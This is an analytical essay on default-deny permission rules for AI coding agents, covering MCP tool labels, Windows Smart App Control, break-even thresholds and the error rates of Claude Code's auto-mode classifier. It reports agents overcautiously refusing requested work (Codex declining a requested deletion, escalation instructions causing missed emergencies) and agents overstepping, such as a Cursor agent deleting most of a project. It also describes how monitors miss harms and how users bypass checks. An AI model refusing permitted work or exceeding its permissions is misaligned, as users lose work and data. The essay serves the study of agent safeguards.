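| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

MCP's defaults imply the third rule. It would eliminate most of the unapproved destructive pairings but greatly increase the number of questions about harmless tools. "Flagged" here means that the simple program wrongly classified the tool as destructive.

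The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% is in effect a result of missing labels. Under this rule, a host doesn't request confirmation for a tool labelled as safe. If developers had labelled all the harmless tools correctly, almost all the confirmation requests for those tools would disappear, and users would keep the protection. Not every such request is due to a missing label, because some developers mark harmless tools as destructive. When developers don't do the work of describing each tool once, users have to do it repeatedly, one confirmation at a time.

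MCP spreads the work of labeling tools among thousands of authors, who already know what their own tools do, so no operator has to compile a master list. That is an advantage over traditional least privilege, and it bears on the complaint that default deny takes as much work to maintain as an allowlist. But many authors haven't labeled their tools, probably because they have little reason to while most hosts ignore the labels.

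The last row of the table shows what would happen if every destructive tool refused to run without a person's answer. Nothing destructive would run unapproved, but 71% of the pairings would end in a refusal, mostly because the host had no way to show the question. In some of these cases the user would already have approved the call in the host, but the server would refuse because it couldn't see the approval. Asking for approval also requires someone to be there to answer. When the researchers ran Codex without an interactive user, it refused to delete even the note they had asked it to delete.

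The 5.4% that remains under the labelling rule consists of destructive tools labelled as safe. They are the MCP equivalent of confident but wrong forecasts, and no default for missing labels will catch them. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts could ask before using any tool that isn't read-only, which would catch tools wrongly marked non-destructive but would mean asking more often.

These percentages count pairings of a tool with an application, not calls. A tool that agents use often counts the same as one that nobody has ever run, so the figures don't show how often a user would see a question. They also depend on which applications the researchers included. Adding seven closed-source ones, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the current unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%.

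The 82.6% covers only harmless tools that looked dangerous, which are a minority of harmless tools. When the researchers reviewed 40 repositories in full, they found that only 319 of 1,519 tools were destructive. The same review showed that the simple program had missed most of the destructive tools, and including those raises the 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The study measures whether a person gets the chance to say no, but it doesn't measure whether that person reads the question.

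### Windows Smart App Control

Microsoft met the enumeration problem long before agents did. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* (2017) mentions the difficulty of creating and maintaining a comprehensive list of allowed and denied programs, and presents a product that was meant to make such control practical for most customers. Smart App Control, a later feature for consumers, relies mainly on prediction. Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* describes what happens when someone tries to run a program:

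1. A cloud service tries to predict whether the program is safe. Windows runs the program if the service is confident that it is safe, and blocks it if the service judges it malicious or unwanted.
2. If the service can't make a confident prediction, Windows checks whether the program has a valid digital signature, and runs it if so.
3. If the program has no valid signature, Windows blocks it.

According to Microsoft, the service can make predictions about some programs that are new to it. In its guidance for businesses, which can use the same service, Microsoft says the service "isn't a 'list' of apps" and draws on trillions of signals, processed every 24 hours. The set of automatically approved programs can therefore grow without anyone adding programs to it by name.

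When Windows can't determine whether a program is safe, it relies on the program's signature instead. A signature identifies the publisher and proves that nobody has altered the code since the publisher signed it. It doesn't prove that the code is harmless, and Microsoft warns that even software from a trustworthy source may be unsafe to run.

Windows accepts a signature only if the certificate behind it comes from an organisation in Microsoft's Trusted Root Program. Lawrence (2026), a member of the Microsoft Defender team, explains in a personal blog post, *Smart App Control*, that a certificate authority that users or administrators have added to their own machines doesn't count. So although Microsoft has no list of permitted programs, it still relies on a list of organisations whose certificates can get an unknown program past the check.

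That list is far easier to maintain than a list of programs. It serves every Windows user, and a developer with an accepted certificate can release a new program that runs on the first day without anyone approving it. Checking certificates instead of listing programs solves most of the enumeration problem for software that has an identifiable publisher. It doesn't help with an unsigned program that the service doesn't recognise, and users can't make an exception for a single program. Microsoft advises them either to turn the whole feature off or to ask the developer to sign the program.

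Businesses have more options, and Microsoft's instructions to them show how administrators end up building an allowlist again. If the service can't predict whether a legitimate program is safe, an administrator has to write a rule for it, arrange a trusted signature or install it through approved software. Microsoft gives the example of a fictional healthcare company with hundreds of internal applications, nearly all at least partly unsigned. Its administrator starts with Smart App Control's policy, then adds rules for the company's own certificates, its installation software and several folders.

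Microsoft notes that the service may fail to recognise programs that update themselves or create new program files while they run. Coding agents do this too. A script that an agent wrote a minute ago has no reputation or publisher, so a system like this one has little basis for judging it unless it examines what the script does. Smart App Control blocks some scripts without examining them. Lawrence lists 40 file types, including common kinds of Windows script, that it won't open from the Windows desktop if they came from an untrusted source such as the internet. Nobody can override the block in the dialog box or edit the list.

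Lawrence says that Smart App Control works well for most consumers but causes too much friction for developers and businesses, who often run unsigned or little-known code. Windows therefore turns the feature off for them. According to Microsoft's *App & browser control in the Windows Security App*, the feature can start in an evaluation mode that blocks nothing while Windows checks whether the user is a good candidate. If so, Windows turns the feature on. Microsoft tells developers that the test is essentially whether the feature would get in the user's way too often.

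Windows switches the feature off for the people who would have had the most false blocks. This is sensible for a consumer product, but it limits what the product's success can prove. Those who keep the feature mostly run well-known software, which gives a predictor plenty to learn from. An agent that writes and runs its own code is more like the developers Windows excludes, so good results among ordinary consumers would be weak evidence of how default deny would work for agents.

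Until this year, turning Smart App Control off was close to permanent, because turning it back on meant resetting or reinstalling Windows. Some of Microsoft's help pages still describe that outdated requirement. Microsoft's *April 30, 2026—KB5083806 (OS Build 28000.1896) Preview* (2026) announced the gradual release of a switch in the Windows Security settings that can turn the feature off and back on. According to Clubic's *Microsoft corrige un bug particulièrement malvenu pour la sécurité de votre PC*, an update on October 13 disabled the switch on some computers where the feature was off, and an optional update on October 28 repaired it for the two newest versions of Windows 11. Someone with a blocked program can now turn the protection off, run the program and turn the protection back on, but every other unknown program can also run while it is off.

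## How do unequal error costs set the default?

Windows turns Smart App Control off for developers because wrongly blocking harmless programs would disrupt their work too much. The acceptable level of disruption depends on the value to them of a harmless program and the damage a harmful one would do. For an agent's actions, these two amounts can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and that difference largely determines how strict the default should be.

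### The break-even probability

Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful. Running it brings a benefit B if it is harmless and a loss L if it is harmful, and refusing it brings neither. On average, running gains (1 − p)B and loses pL. The action is worth running only if the gain is larger, which simplifies to

p < B / (B + L)

For the cleanup script on the build server, let B, the value of the freed disk space, be 10, and let L, the loss from deleting the release, be 10,000. These numbers are illustrative and could be in dollars or minutes of work, since only their ratio matters. The threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. In the earlier example, the system estimated a 10% chance that the script would delete the release. Running it would gain 9 on average and lose 1,000, so the guard should refuse it despite the estimated 90% chance that it is harmless. An upper estimate that leaves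 out the worst 1% of cases would also be too loose for this script.

The more harm an action could do, the lower the probability of harm at which it should be denied. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the example, the bank earns 2% on a good payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a good payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. By these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%. Likewise, an agent's delete command should be denied at a much lower probability of harm when it targets a release archive than when it targets a cache.

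The idea of declining uncertain cases at a cost comes from a pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected cost of the best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If every error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the classifier should answer only when it gives its best answer a probability above 1 − c. At c = 0.001, that probability must be above 99.9%. Refusing an action corresponds to abstaining, though a system could also send the action to a reviewer, a third option with its own cost.

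Someone still has to supply the error costs, and Franc and colleagues note that this is hard when the costs are in different units, such as lost data and an engineer's time. An operator can instead set a limit on the average risk of approved actions and approve as many as possible within it. Franc and colleagues prove that this also leads to a cut-off on each action's risk. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* takes a similar approach.

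The method in that 2026 paper limits the share of harmful cases among those the system allows, and it blocks an input if harm is predicted or the prediction is uncertain. The limit has a weakness when applied to agents, because thousands of trivial actions, such as harmless file reads, can keep the harmful share low enough to permit one risky deletion.

The agent may also weigh errors differently from its operator. *OverAct* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to an agent's choice of tools, where the errors are leaving out a tool the task needs and calling one it doesn't. If the agent in effect treats an omission as the worse error, its threshold drops and it calls marginally relevant tools. An operator who cares more about lost data than unfinished work therefore has a reason to set the threshold outside the agent.

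### How many harmless runs it takes

In practice, nobody knows p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A cautious system can allow for these errors by comparing the threshold with an upper bound on p instead of a single estimate.

Suppose the only evidence about an action is its own record. If its true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance drops below 5%, n harmless runs rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence. The chance reaches 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon with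 no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

Bringing the bound for the cleanup script down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and gives the exact figure as 2,995. The number grows in proportion to the loss:

| Loss if harmful, relative to the benefit if harmless | Highest acceptable probability of harm | Harmless runs needed |
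|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | About 33 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A single harmful result among the runs would raise the third figure from 3,000 to about 4,700.

Using the upper bound is stricter than minimising average cost, which requires only the best estimate of p. If every harm rate seemed equally likely at the start, the best estimate after n harmless runs would be 1/(n + 2), and about 1,000 runs would be enough. Someone with good reason to think cleanup scripts rarely delete releases would need fewer. But that reason has to come from experience with other scripts, and a system that judges each action separately can't use that experience.

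The runs also count for less if they aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs came from 300 servers, ten on each, with a weak correlation of 0.1 between results on the same server. Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of runs by 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,600 runs and a bound of 0.19%, almost twice the threshold. Worse, the test servers may differ from the real one. If their settings files never listed the release folder, even a million harmless runs would be no evidence about a server whose file lists it.

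When error costs are this unequal, a system that judges each action only by its own record would auto-approve little besides commands that agents have already run thousands of times. The objection is right that such a system amounts to a lookup table. As error costs become more unequal, default deny gets closer to a list of heavily tested actions, unless the system can use evidence from similar actions.

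A guard can get evidence from the settings file as well as from trials. *SafeCommit* (2026) tested a gate that lets an agent act only if the gate can certify from the evidence that the action is safe. When the gate had no way to gather more evidence, it fell back on a cautious alternative in 52.8% of episodes. Allowing one targeted check reduced this to 2.4% and raised task success from 44.7% to 95.1%, with little change in unsafe actions. The benchmark was easy for such checks, since each episode had only three to six possible situations and every check gave a reliable yes or no.

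### What Anthropic gained and lost by loosening its check

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error in Claude Code's auto mode, as it stood in March 2026. Auto mode checks actions in two stages. First, a fast model instructed to err on the side of blocking decides whether to block an action. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it at more length and can allow it.

Anthropic measured the rate of false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the rate of missed harms on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed harms from 6.6% to 17%. It can only release actions that the first stage would have blocked, so it effectively loosens a strict default.

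Whether the loosening is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are, which these samples don't measure. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Over 1,000 actions, the second stage then prevents about 81 false blocks and lets through an extra 0.104 harmful actions, or about one per 10,000 actions. If a false block causes a loss of B and a missed harm a loss of L, the second stage is worthwhile only while L is less than about 780 times B (81B > 0.104L). At the cleanup script's ratio of 1,000, the stricter first stage would do better alone. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the limit rises to about 7,800 and adding the second stage is better.

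The figure of 780 is rough because it rests on only 52 harmful cases. The check missed about nine of them (17%), which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), which tested quick models as gates for agents, concludes that promising a 5% miss rate takes either several hundred positive cases or a conservative margin. Anthropic also tried the check on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, where the second stage raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%. With those rates, the limit would be about 2,100 instead of 780.

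The harm from a false block may also be much smaller than B. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another way after a block, so the harm is a single retry. If that harm is a tenth of B, the loosening is worthwhile only while L is less than 78 times B, which makes the second stage much harder to justify. But false blocks accumulate, and auto mode stops the agent and turns to the human after 20 denials in a session. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked calls, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

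These error rates don't directly measure how well the check handles unpredictable effects. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Better information can help the classifier both predict effects and judge consent. By August, Anthropic had given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks built with the safety company Apollo Research had also fallen from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's August post gives no matching false-block rate, so part of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions.

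### When refusing does damage too

So far, we have assumed that refusing an action loses only its benefit. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar assumption when they called a refusal of permission safe. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that this was reasonable for the systems they had in mind, which existed to let people use stored information. If such a system denies Alice another file, she still has everything she had before. But when software controls a physical object, a refusal can leave the object doing something dangerous, with nobody able to stop it.

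Massacci gives two examples, neither of which fits perfectly. The first is an attack that flooded building controllers in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta with network traffic in the autumn of 2016. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reports that the controllers in at least two buildings responded by rebooting over and over, so the heating never worked. Limiting the traffic fixed the problem. The fit is imperfect because no one was refused permission to do anything, so Massacci has to ask what would have happened if the controllers had also rejected manual access. Still, the case shows that a device's automatic response to trouble can itself cause harm.

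The second example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down. In each of two fatal crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. Massacci describes the Ethiopian Airlines pilots in March 2019 as asking for control and having their override denied. But according to Fortune (2020), the pilots could disable the system with two cockpit switches, and FlightGlobal's account of the inquiry indicates that the crew had used them. With the switches off, moving the controls by hand took more force than the pilots could manage. They apparently reversed the switches to reduce that force, which also reactivated MCAS, and it pushed the aircraft into its final dive.

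Switching off the automatic system didn't return the aircraft to a safe state. This supports Massacci's conclusion, but by a different route, because the software didn't refuse a request. The case also supports default deny in one respect. MCAS was software acting on bad information, and a rule that stopped it from moving the nose based on a single sensor might have prevented the dives. A designer can block an automated action like this without denying a person control.

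Refusing an action can itself be dangerous when the agent is in control. Researchers who train AI systems to avoid side effects often measure impact against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that this works for a cleaning robot, which can safely stop, but not for a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that one version of this baseline, which compares each step with inaction, may bias agents toward doing nothing when safety requires them to act.

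The threshold can include this. Let D be the damage that refusing causes, over and above the missed benefit. Running is now better if (1 − p)B − pL is greater than −D, which gives

p < (B + D) / (B + L)

Suppose the full disk is stopping every team's builds, and leaving it full costs 990. The threshold for refusing the cleanup script then rises from a 0.1% chance of harm to about 10%, even though the script hasn't changed. If the script has a 10% chance of deleting the release, running it loses 991 on average, about the same as the 990 lost by refusing it. If refusing cost as much as deleting the release (D = L), running the script would be the better choice however likely the deletion.

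The same damage is easy to count twice here. Elkan insists that every cost be measured from one baseline, ideally the situation just before the decision, and shows that a widely used loan dataset doesn't follow this rule. If B is the value of getting the builds working again, D can't also include the harm from broken builds. In the example, B covers only the convenience of spare space, and D covers what happens if the disk stays full.

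*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting varies from case to case. An agent's guard would need something similar, since refusing the same script might do no harm on a quiet Sunday but a great deal on the morning of a release. The guard therefore has to predict the consequences of refusing an action as well as those of allowing it. Even if it treats unpredictable actions as dangerous, it can't assume that refusing them is harmless.

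*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of what happens when a system ignores the cost of refusing. It tested agents that could dispatch emergency responders and send public alerts, using simulated tools and material from real emergency calls. Some scenarios contained attacks designed to make the agent ignore an emergency or raise a false alarm. Others were real emergencies with no attack, where the agent had to act.

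One defence was an instruction to escalate rather than act when in doubt. It raised the share of urgent cases missed from 44% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.5% to 100% for GPT-5, and from 37.5% to 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate of successful attacks fell by at most 3.7 percentage points, partly because few attacks had succeeded without the instruction. On the researchers' own scale, the instruction increased total harm for all three models.

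The 100% figures are less dramatic than they look, because the percentages for Sonnet and GPT-5 imply only eight or nine urgent cases each, and both models were already failing many of them. Escalating to a human also seems not to have counted as a response, though at a real dispatch centre someone might have picked up the call. Still, Haiku faced 40 urgent scenarios and moved in the same direction. When missing an emergency can be fatal, refusal is the more dangerous default.

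### Irreversible losses

A defender of default deny might reply that some losses are too serious for this kind of arithmetic, and that no amount of disk space would justify letting the script risk the only copy of something irreplaceable. The formula partly supports this, since the threshold approaches zero as L grows with B and D fixed.

Taken literally, though, a rule that refuses any action with some probability of irreversible harm would block almost everything. Nearly every action that changes a file has a tiny chance of destroying something important, and the rule of three's upper bound on that chance never reaches zero, however many runs go well. Only actions that a checker could prove harmless would pass.

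A ban on a kind of action is more workable than a ban on a level of probability. Claude Code has "hard denies" of this sort. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user has asked for it. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This makes sense for leaks because they are irreversible and seldom urgent, so L is large and D is small.

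The reply fails when refusing can also cause an irreversible loss. Suppose that refusing carries a probability q of the same loss L, so that D equals qL. The threshold becomes (B + qL) / (B + L), which approaches q instead of zero as L grows. When L is large enough, its size barely affects the comparison, and the better choice is whichever is less likely to cause the loss. If a full disk has a 2% chance of ruining the only backup of the release, running the script is justified as long as its chance of causing the same loss is no more than about 2.1%, even though the release is irreplaceable.

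The remaining argument for refusing is that it often leaves the choice open. An engineer can run the script an hour later, after somebody has read the settings file, but can't restore a deleted release. The delay is worthwhile if nothing needs the disk space within that hour. If the nightly backup needs it in ten minutes, refusing is as irreversible as deleting, because the script would run too late.

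## Why do strict defaults get loosened?

A designer can use the costs of the two errors to decide where to set the threshold, but the users affected by false blocks can usually change it. Saltzer and Schroeder address these users in the last of their eight principles, psychological acceptability. They argue that an interface should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly, and that its controls should match the user's own picture of what needs protecting. They warn that users who have to translate that picture into a very different specification language will make errors.

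A strict default can easily make an agent interrupt its user often. The setting that stops the interruptions is usually a pattern for matching shell commands, which is not how most people think about their files.

### From harmless stops to a broad exception

Suppose the cleanup script on the build server is a Python program. The guard can't read the script's settings file, so it blocks the script. The engineer opens the file, finds only caches listed there, and approves the script by hand. During the afternoon the agent proposes several more small Python scripts, all harmless, and the guard stops each one. After the sixth stop, the engineer adds a rule that lets any command beginning with "python" run. A week later the other team adds the release folder to its settings file. When the agent runs the cleanup script again, the new rule lets it through, although the guard would otherwise have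 blocked it.

OpenAI has seen the middle step of this sequence among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways Codex users respond to frequent stops. Some switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Some write rules that let whole families of commands run outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off. Others keep the prompts but approve commands without fully understanding them.

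In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 reached outside the sandbox. These would have interrupted a user who approved actions manually about once every 14 actions. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720, or 99%.

In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes starting with granular rules in Claude Code, still getting permission prompts, and replacing the rules with a broad allowance. The post now warns that allowing a program by name can permit much more than the task requires. For example, Google's cloud command can read logs but also change infrastructure.

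An exception to a strict default sometimes allows damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong, so these reports can't show how often loosening a default leads to harm.

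Like users, designers loosen defaults. Some MCP hosts ship without an approval step, and Smart App Control turns itself off for developers.

### An allowlist written in haste

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent almost unrestricted shell access. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had given it that access.

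Users also got around the prompts without writing rules. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

A rule like "allow python" is an allowlist entry in the traditional sense. Let E be the set of actions that a user's exceptions cover. The auto-approved set then becomes A(c) ∪ E. An action a in E runs however high its estimated impact U(a, c) is, and E stays the same when the context changes. So even if default deny with a good predictor doesn't amount to an allowlist, its users may add one. Their list is short and takes little work only because each entry is so broad.

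The designers' lists are much more detailed. According to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code comes with about 150 default rules for shell commands, Codex with 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code, and GitHub's Copilot in VS Code with 122 rules in 5,600 lines. Even so, in 52 of the 290 reports, a filter failed because it checked the text of a command and not its effect. A user trying to get back to work writes a single word, which can undo most of the designers' distinctions.

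Interpreters are the worst case. Claude Code applies rules that deny a command before rules that allow one, according to Anthropic's documentation, so a user can block "rm", the usual delete command, while allowing Python. This combination is less careful than it looks, because a Python script can delete the same files without using "rm".

Some products offer the broad exception in the permission prompt itself. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displays several chained commands and offers to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. The user may only want to approve that one change, but accepting the offer also lets Codex use the command on other files without asking. This is the kind of translation error Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*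 (2026) concludes that options to always allow a command reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

Many people would probably reject these permissions if someone spelled them out. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. Outside a sandbox, a rule that allows all Python commands lets the agent read any sensitive file the user can read. The survey didn't check people's settings, so it can't show how many had broken their own limits.

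Anthropic currently deals with hasty allow rules by overriding the broadest ones. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower allow rules still take effect before the classifier. The broad rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Three earlier strict defaults

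Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asked for approval before any system-level change. In *User Account Control* (2008), Microsoft vice president Fathi reported that half of all sessions in the first months included a prompt. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt appeared. Some power users turned UAC off.

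Windows Vista let users turn User Account Control prompts only on or off, while Windows 7 offered four levels. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the new default prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft had compared this default with the strict setting on two groups of ordinary users. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that people became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about one session in 7 under the strict setting and one in 24 under the looser one. The two groups had no meaningful difference in malware infections.

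That is the best evidence here that loosening a default can be harmless, but DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups. He also acknowledges that clever malware avoids the operations that trigger a prompt, so the strict setting had little chance to help. Commenters on the post also objected that, in the test version, a program already running could lower the UAC level without any prompt. An exception that covers a safeguard's own settings can remove all its protection at once.

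Vista's prompts did have one lasting benefit. The annoyance they caused put pressure on developers to update software that had never needed administrator rights. By August 2008, the number of applications and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149.

SELinux, which restricts what each program on a Linux computer can do, was loosened in a different way. Fedora, a free version of Linux, first adopted a strict policy for the whole system. eWeek reported that this policy was too strict for some users, so Fedora Core 2 shipped with SELinux off by default. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) quotes the project as saying that a single strict policy for so many environments was "not feasible". Fedora Core 3 turned SELinux back on with a "targeted" policy, which confined nine network services and left everything else under ordinary Linux rules.

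This version of the default lasted and grew. Sundaram (2006), in *SElinux*, counted 91 services in Fedora Core 4. By February 2008, 94% of the Fedora 8 machines that reported statistics had SELinux enabled, according to Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*. Morris was unsure what the figure meant, partly because "enabled" includes a mode that only warns about violations.

Fedora kept default deny for programs whose needs it could describe. This still took work, because the policy for a program that sets the computer's clock had to specify its files, network port and devices in detail. But a network service does much the same thing every day, so somebody only has to write its policy once. An agent's scripts are less consistent, so Fedora's program-by-program approach is harder to apply to them. An operator might instead set the policy by location, keeping the strict default for the release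 archive and relaxing it in a scratch folder.

Early versions of Android gave users no permission settings to loosen. Before installing an app, they saw a list of the permissions it wanted and could accept all of them or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only about 17% of participants looked at the list, both in an online survey of 308 users and in a lab study of 25. Ten of the lab participants knew about the list but didn't look at it, and three of those volunteered that they used to. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so warnings didn't help users much in telling risky apps from ordinary ones. Still, 20% of the lab participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Android 6.0 later replaced most of these all-or-nothing decisions with requests for sensitive permissions while an app is running.

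### Fatigue or sound judgment?

Users who loosen a strict default may be right to do so. They have seen it block hundreds of harmless actions, and they conclude that the interruptions aren't worth their time.

At ten seconds each, answering the 720 prompts in OpenAI's snapshot would take two hours. If the seven actions the reviewer denied were all harmful, and a person would have caught every one, then as a rough estimate the prompts are worth the time if a harmful action would take more than about 17 minutes to fix, on average. If the person would have caught only one of the seven, that threshold rises to two hours. Someone who knows they would click through the prompts anyway loses little by turning them off, so fatigue can make loosening a sensible decision.

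A user may be right that nearly all Python commands are harmless and still be wrong to exempt them all, because the average harm depends heavily on rare disasters. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

Some evidence suggests that users loosen defaults out of judgment. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But the most common reason for interrupting was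 to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The higher rate therefore doesn't show that people are watching for danger, and an interruption can come too late to prevent a deletion. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues found signs of judgment, with 76.6% of respondents saying they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 82.2% more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

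According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may be paying attention to requests that deserve it and clicking through the rest, or plans may give them more to disagree with than routine commands do. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more direct evidence of fatigue, because the testers stopped fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

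People don't seem to want loose rules at first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants without a software background set standing rules before supervising a simulated day of agent actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The day had only 18 actions, too few to show whether people would switch from "ask" to "allow" after weeks of prompts. Individual approvals were a bigger problem in that experiment than loose rules. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the user's request and still ran, people had approved 133 one at a time, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

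Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures concern their own products, and both companies published them in posts promoting automatic review as the replacement for prompts, so they have a reason to make manual approval look bad. Independent sources, including Zhong and colleagues and the software developer Willison, agree that approval fatigue is real but don't confirm the companies' percentages.

Data on where people run the 25% of sessions that start with checks bypassed could separate the two explanations. Anthropic's documentation tells people to use that mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. If most of these sessions run there, users are following sensible advice, but if most run on ordinary machines, fatigue becomes a more likely explanation.

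The timing of broad rules would also help distinguish fatigue from judgment. If people loosen defaults out of fatigue, they should write rules straight after a burst of prompts and make them much wider than the commands they had just approved. If they are using judgment, the rules should be narrower, and they might delete them when the task is over. Anthropic reports that the share of users with permissive rules is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but this may partly reflect old rules that nobody has removed.

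The most useful study would compare harm among similar users doing similar tasks, with and without broad exceptions. Anthropic has compared harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions, but its comparison leaves out sessions in which users had bypassed the checks.

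## What can be done with an uncertain action besides refusing it?

Users write broad exceptions mostly because a guard keeps stopping them, so they have less reason to do so if the system can handle an uncertain action without refusing it. Sending uncertain actions to a further check also matters to the objection, because the auto-approved set then determines only what the agent can do unchecked, and a new kind of action can still run.

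The system has five main fallbacks, listed here roughly from least to most overhead per action. It can refuse with a reason so that the agent tries a safer route, preview the action, run it where the damage is contained or reversible, ask a model to review it, or ask a person. The order is different for setup effort. A sandbox adds little overhead to each command, but Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

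### Refusing with a reason

When the guard refuses an action, it can also return the reason, so the agent can look for an action the guard can predict. Without the reason, the agent learns only that it can't take the action it tried.

Claude Code's handling of deletions is a good example. Shell commands often refer to a folder through a variable, a short name that stands for the folder's path. If the agent tries to delete the folder and the variable's value isn't in the conversation, the classifier (the model that reviews the agent's actions) can't determine what would be deleted, so it blocks the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the block clears when the user names the exact path or the agent resubmits the command with the path written out. The new command may delete the same files, but the classifier can now identify them, and nobody has to add anything to an allowlist.

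On the build server, the agent could respond to a refusal by proposing to delete one named build cache instead of running the cleanup script. It would then be clear what the deletion affects, but not whether the engineer wants it. Claude Code also blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and a request to "free some space" doesn't specify any.

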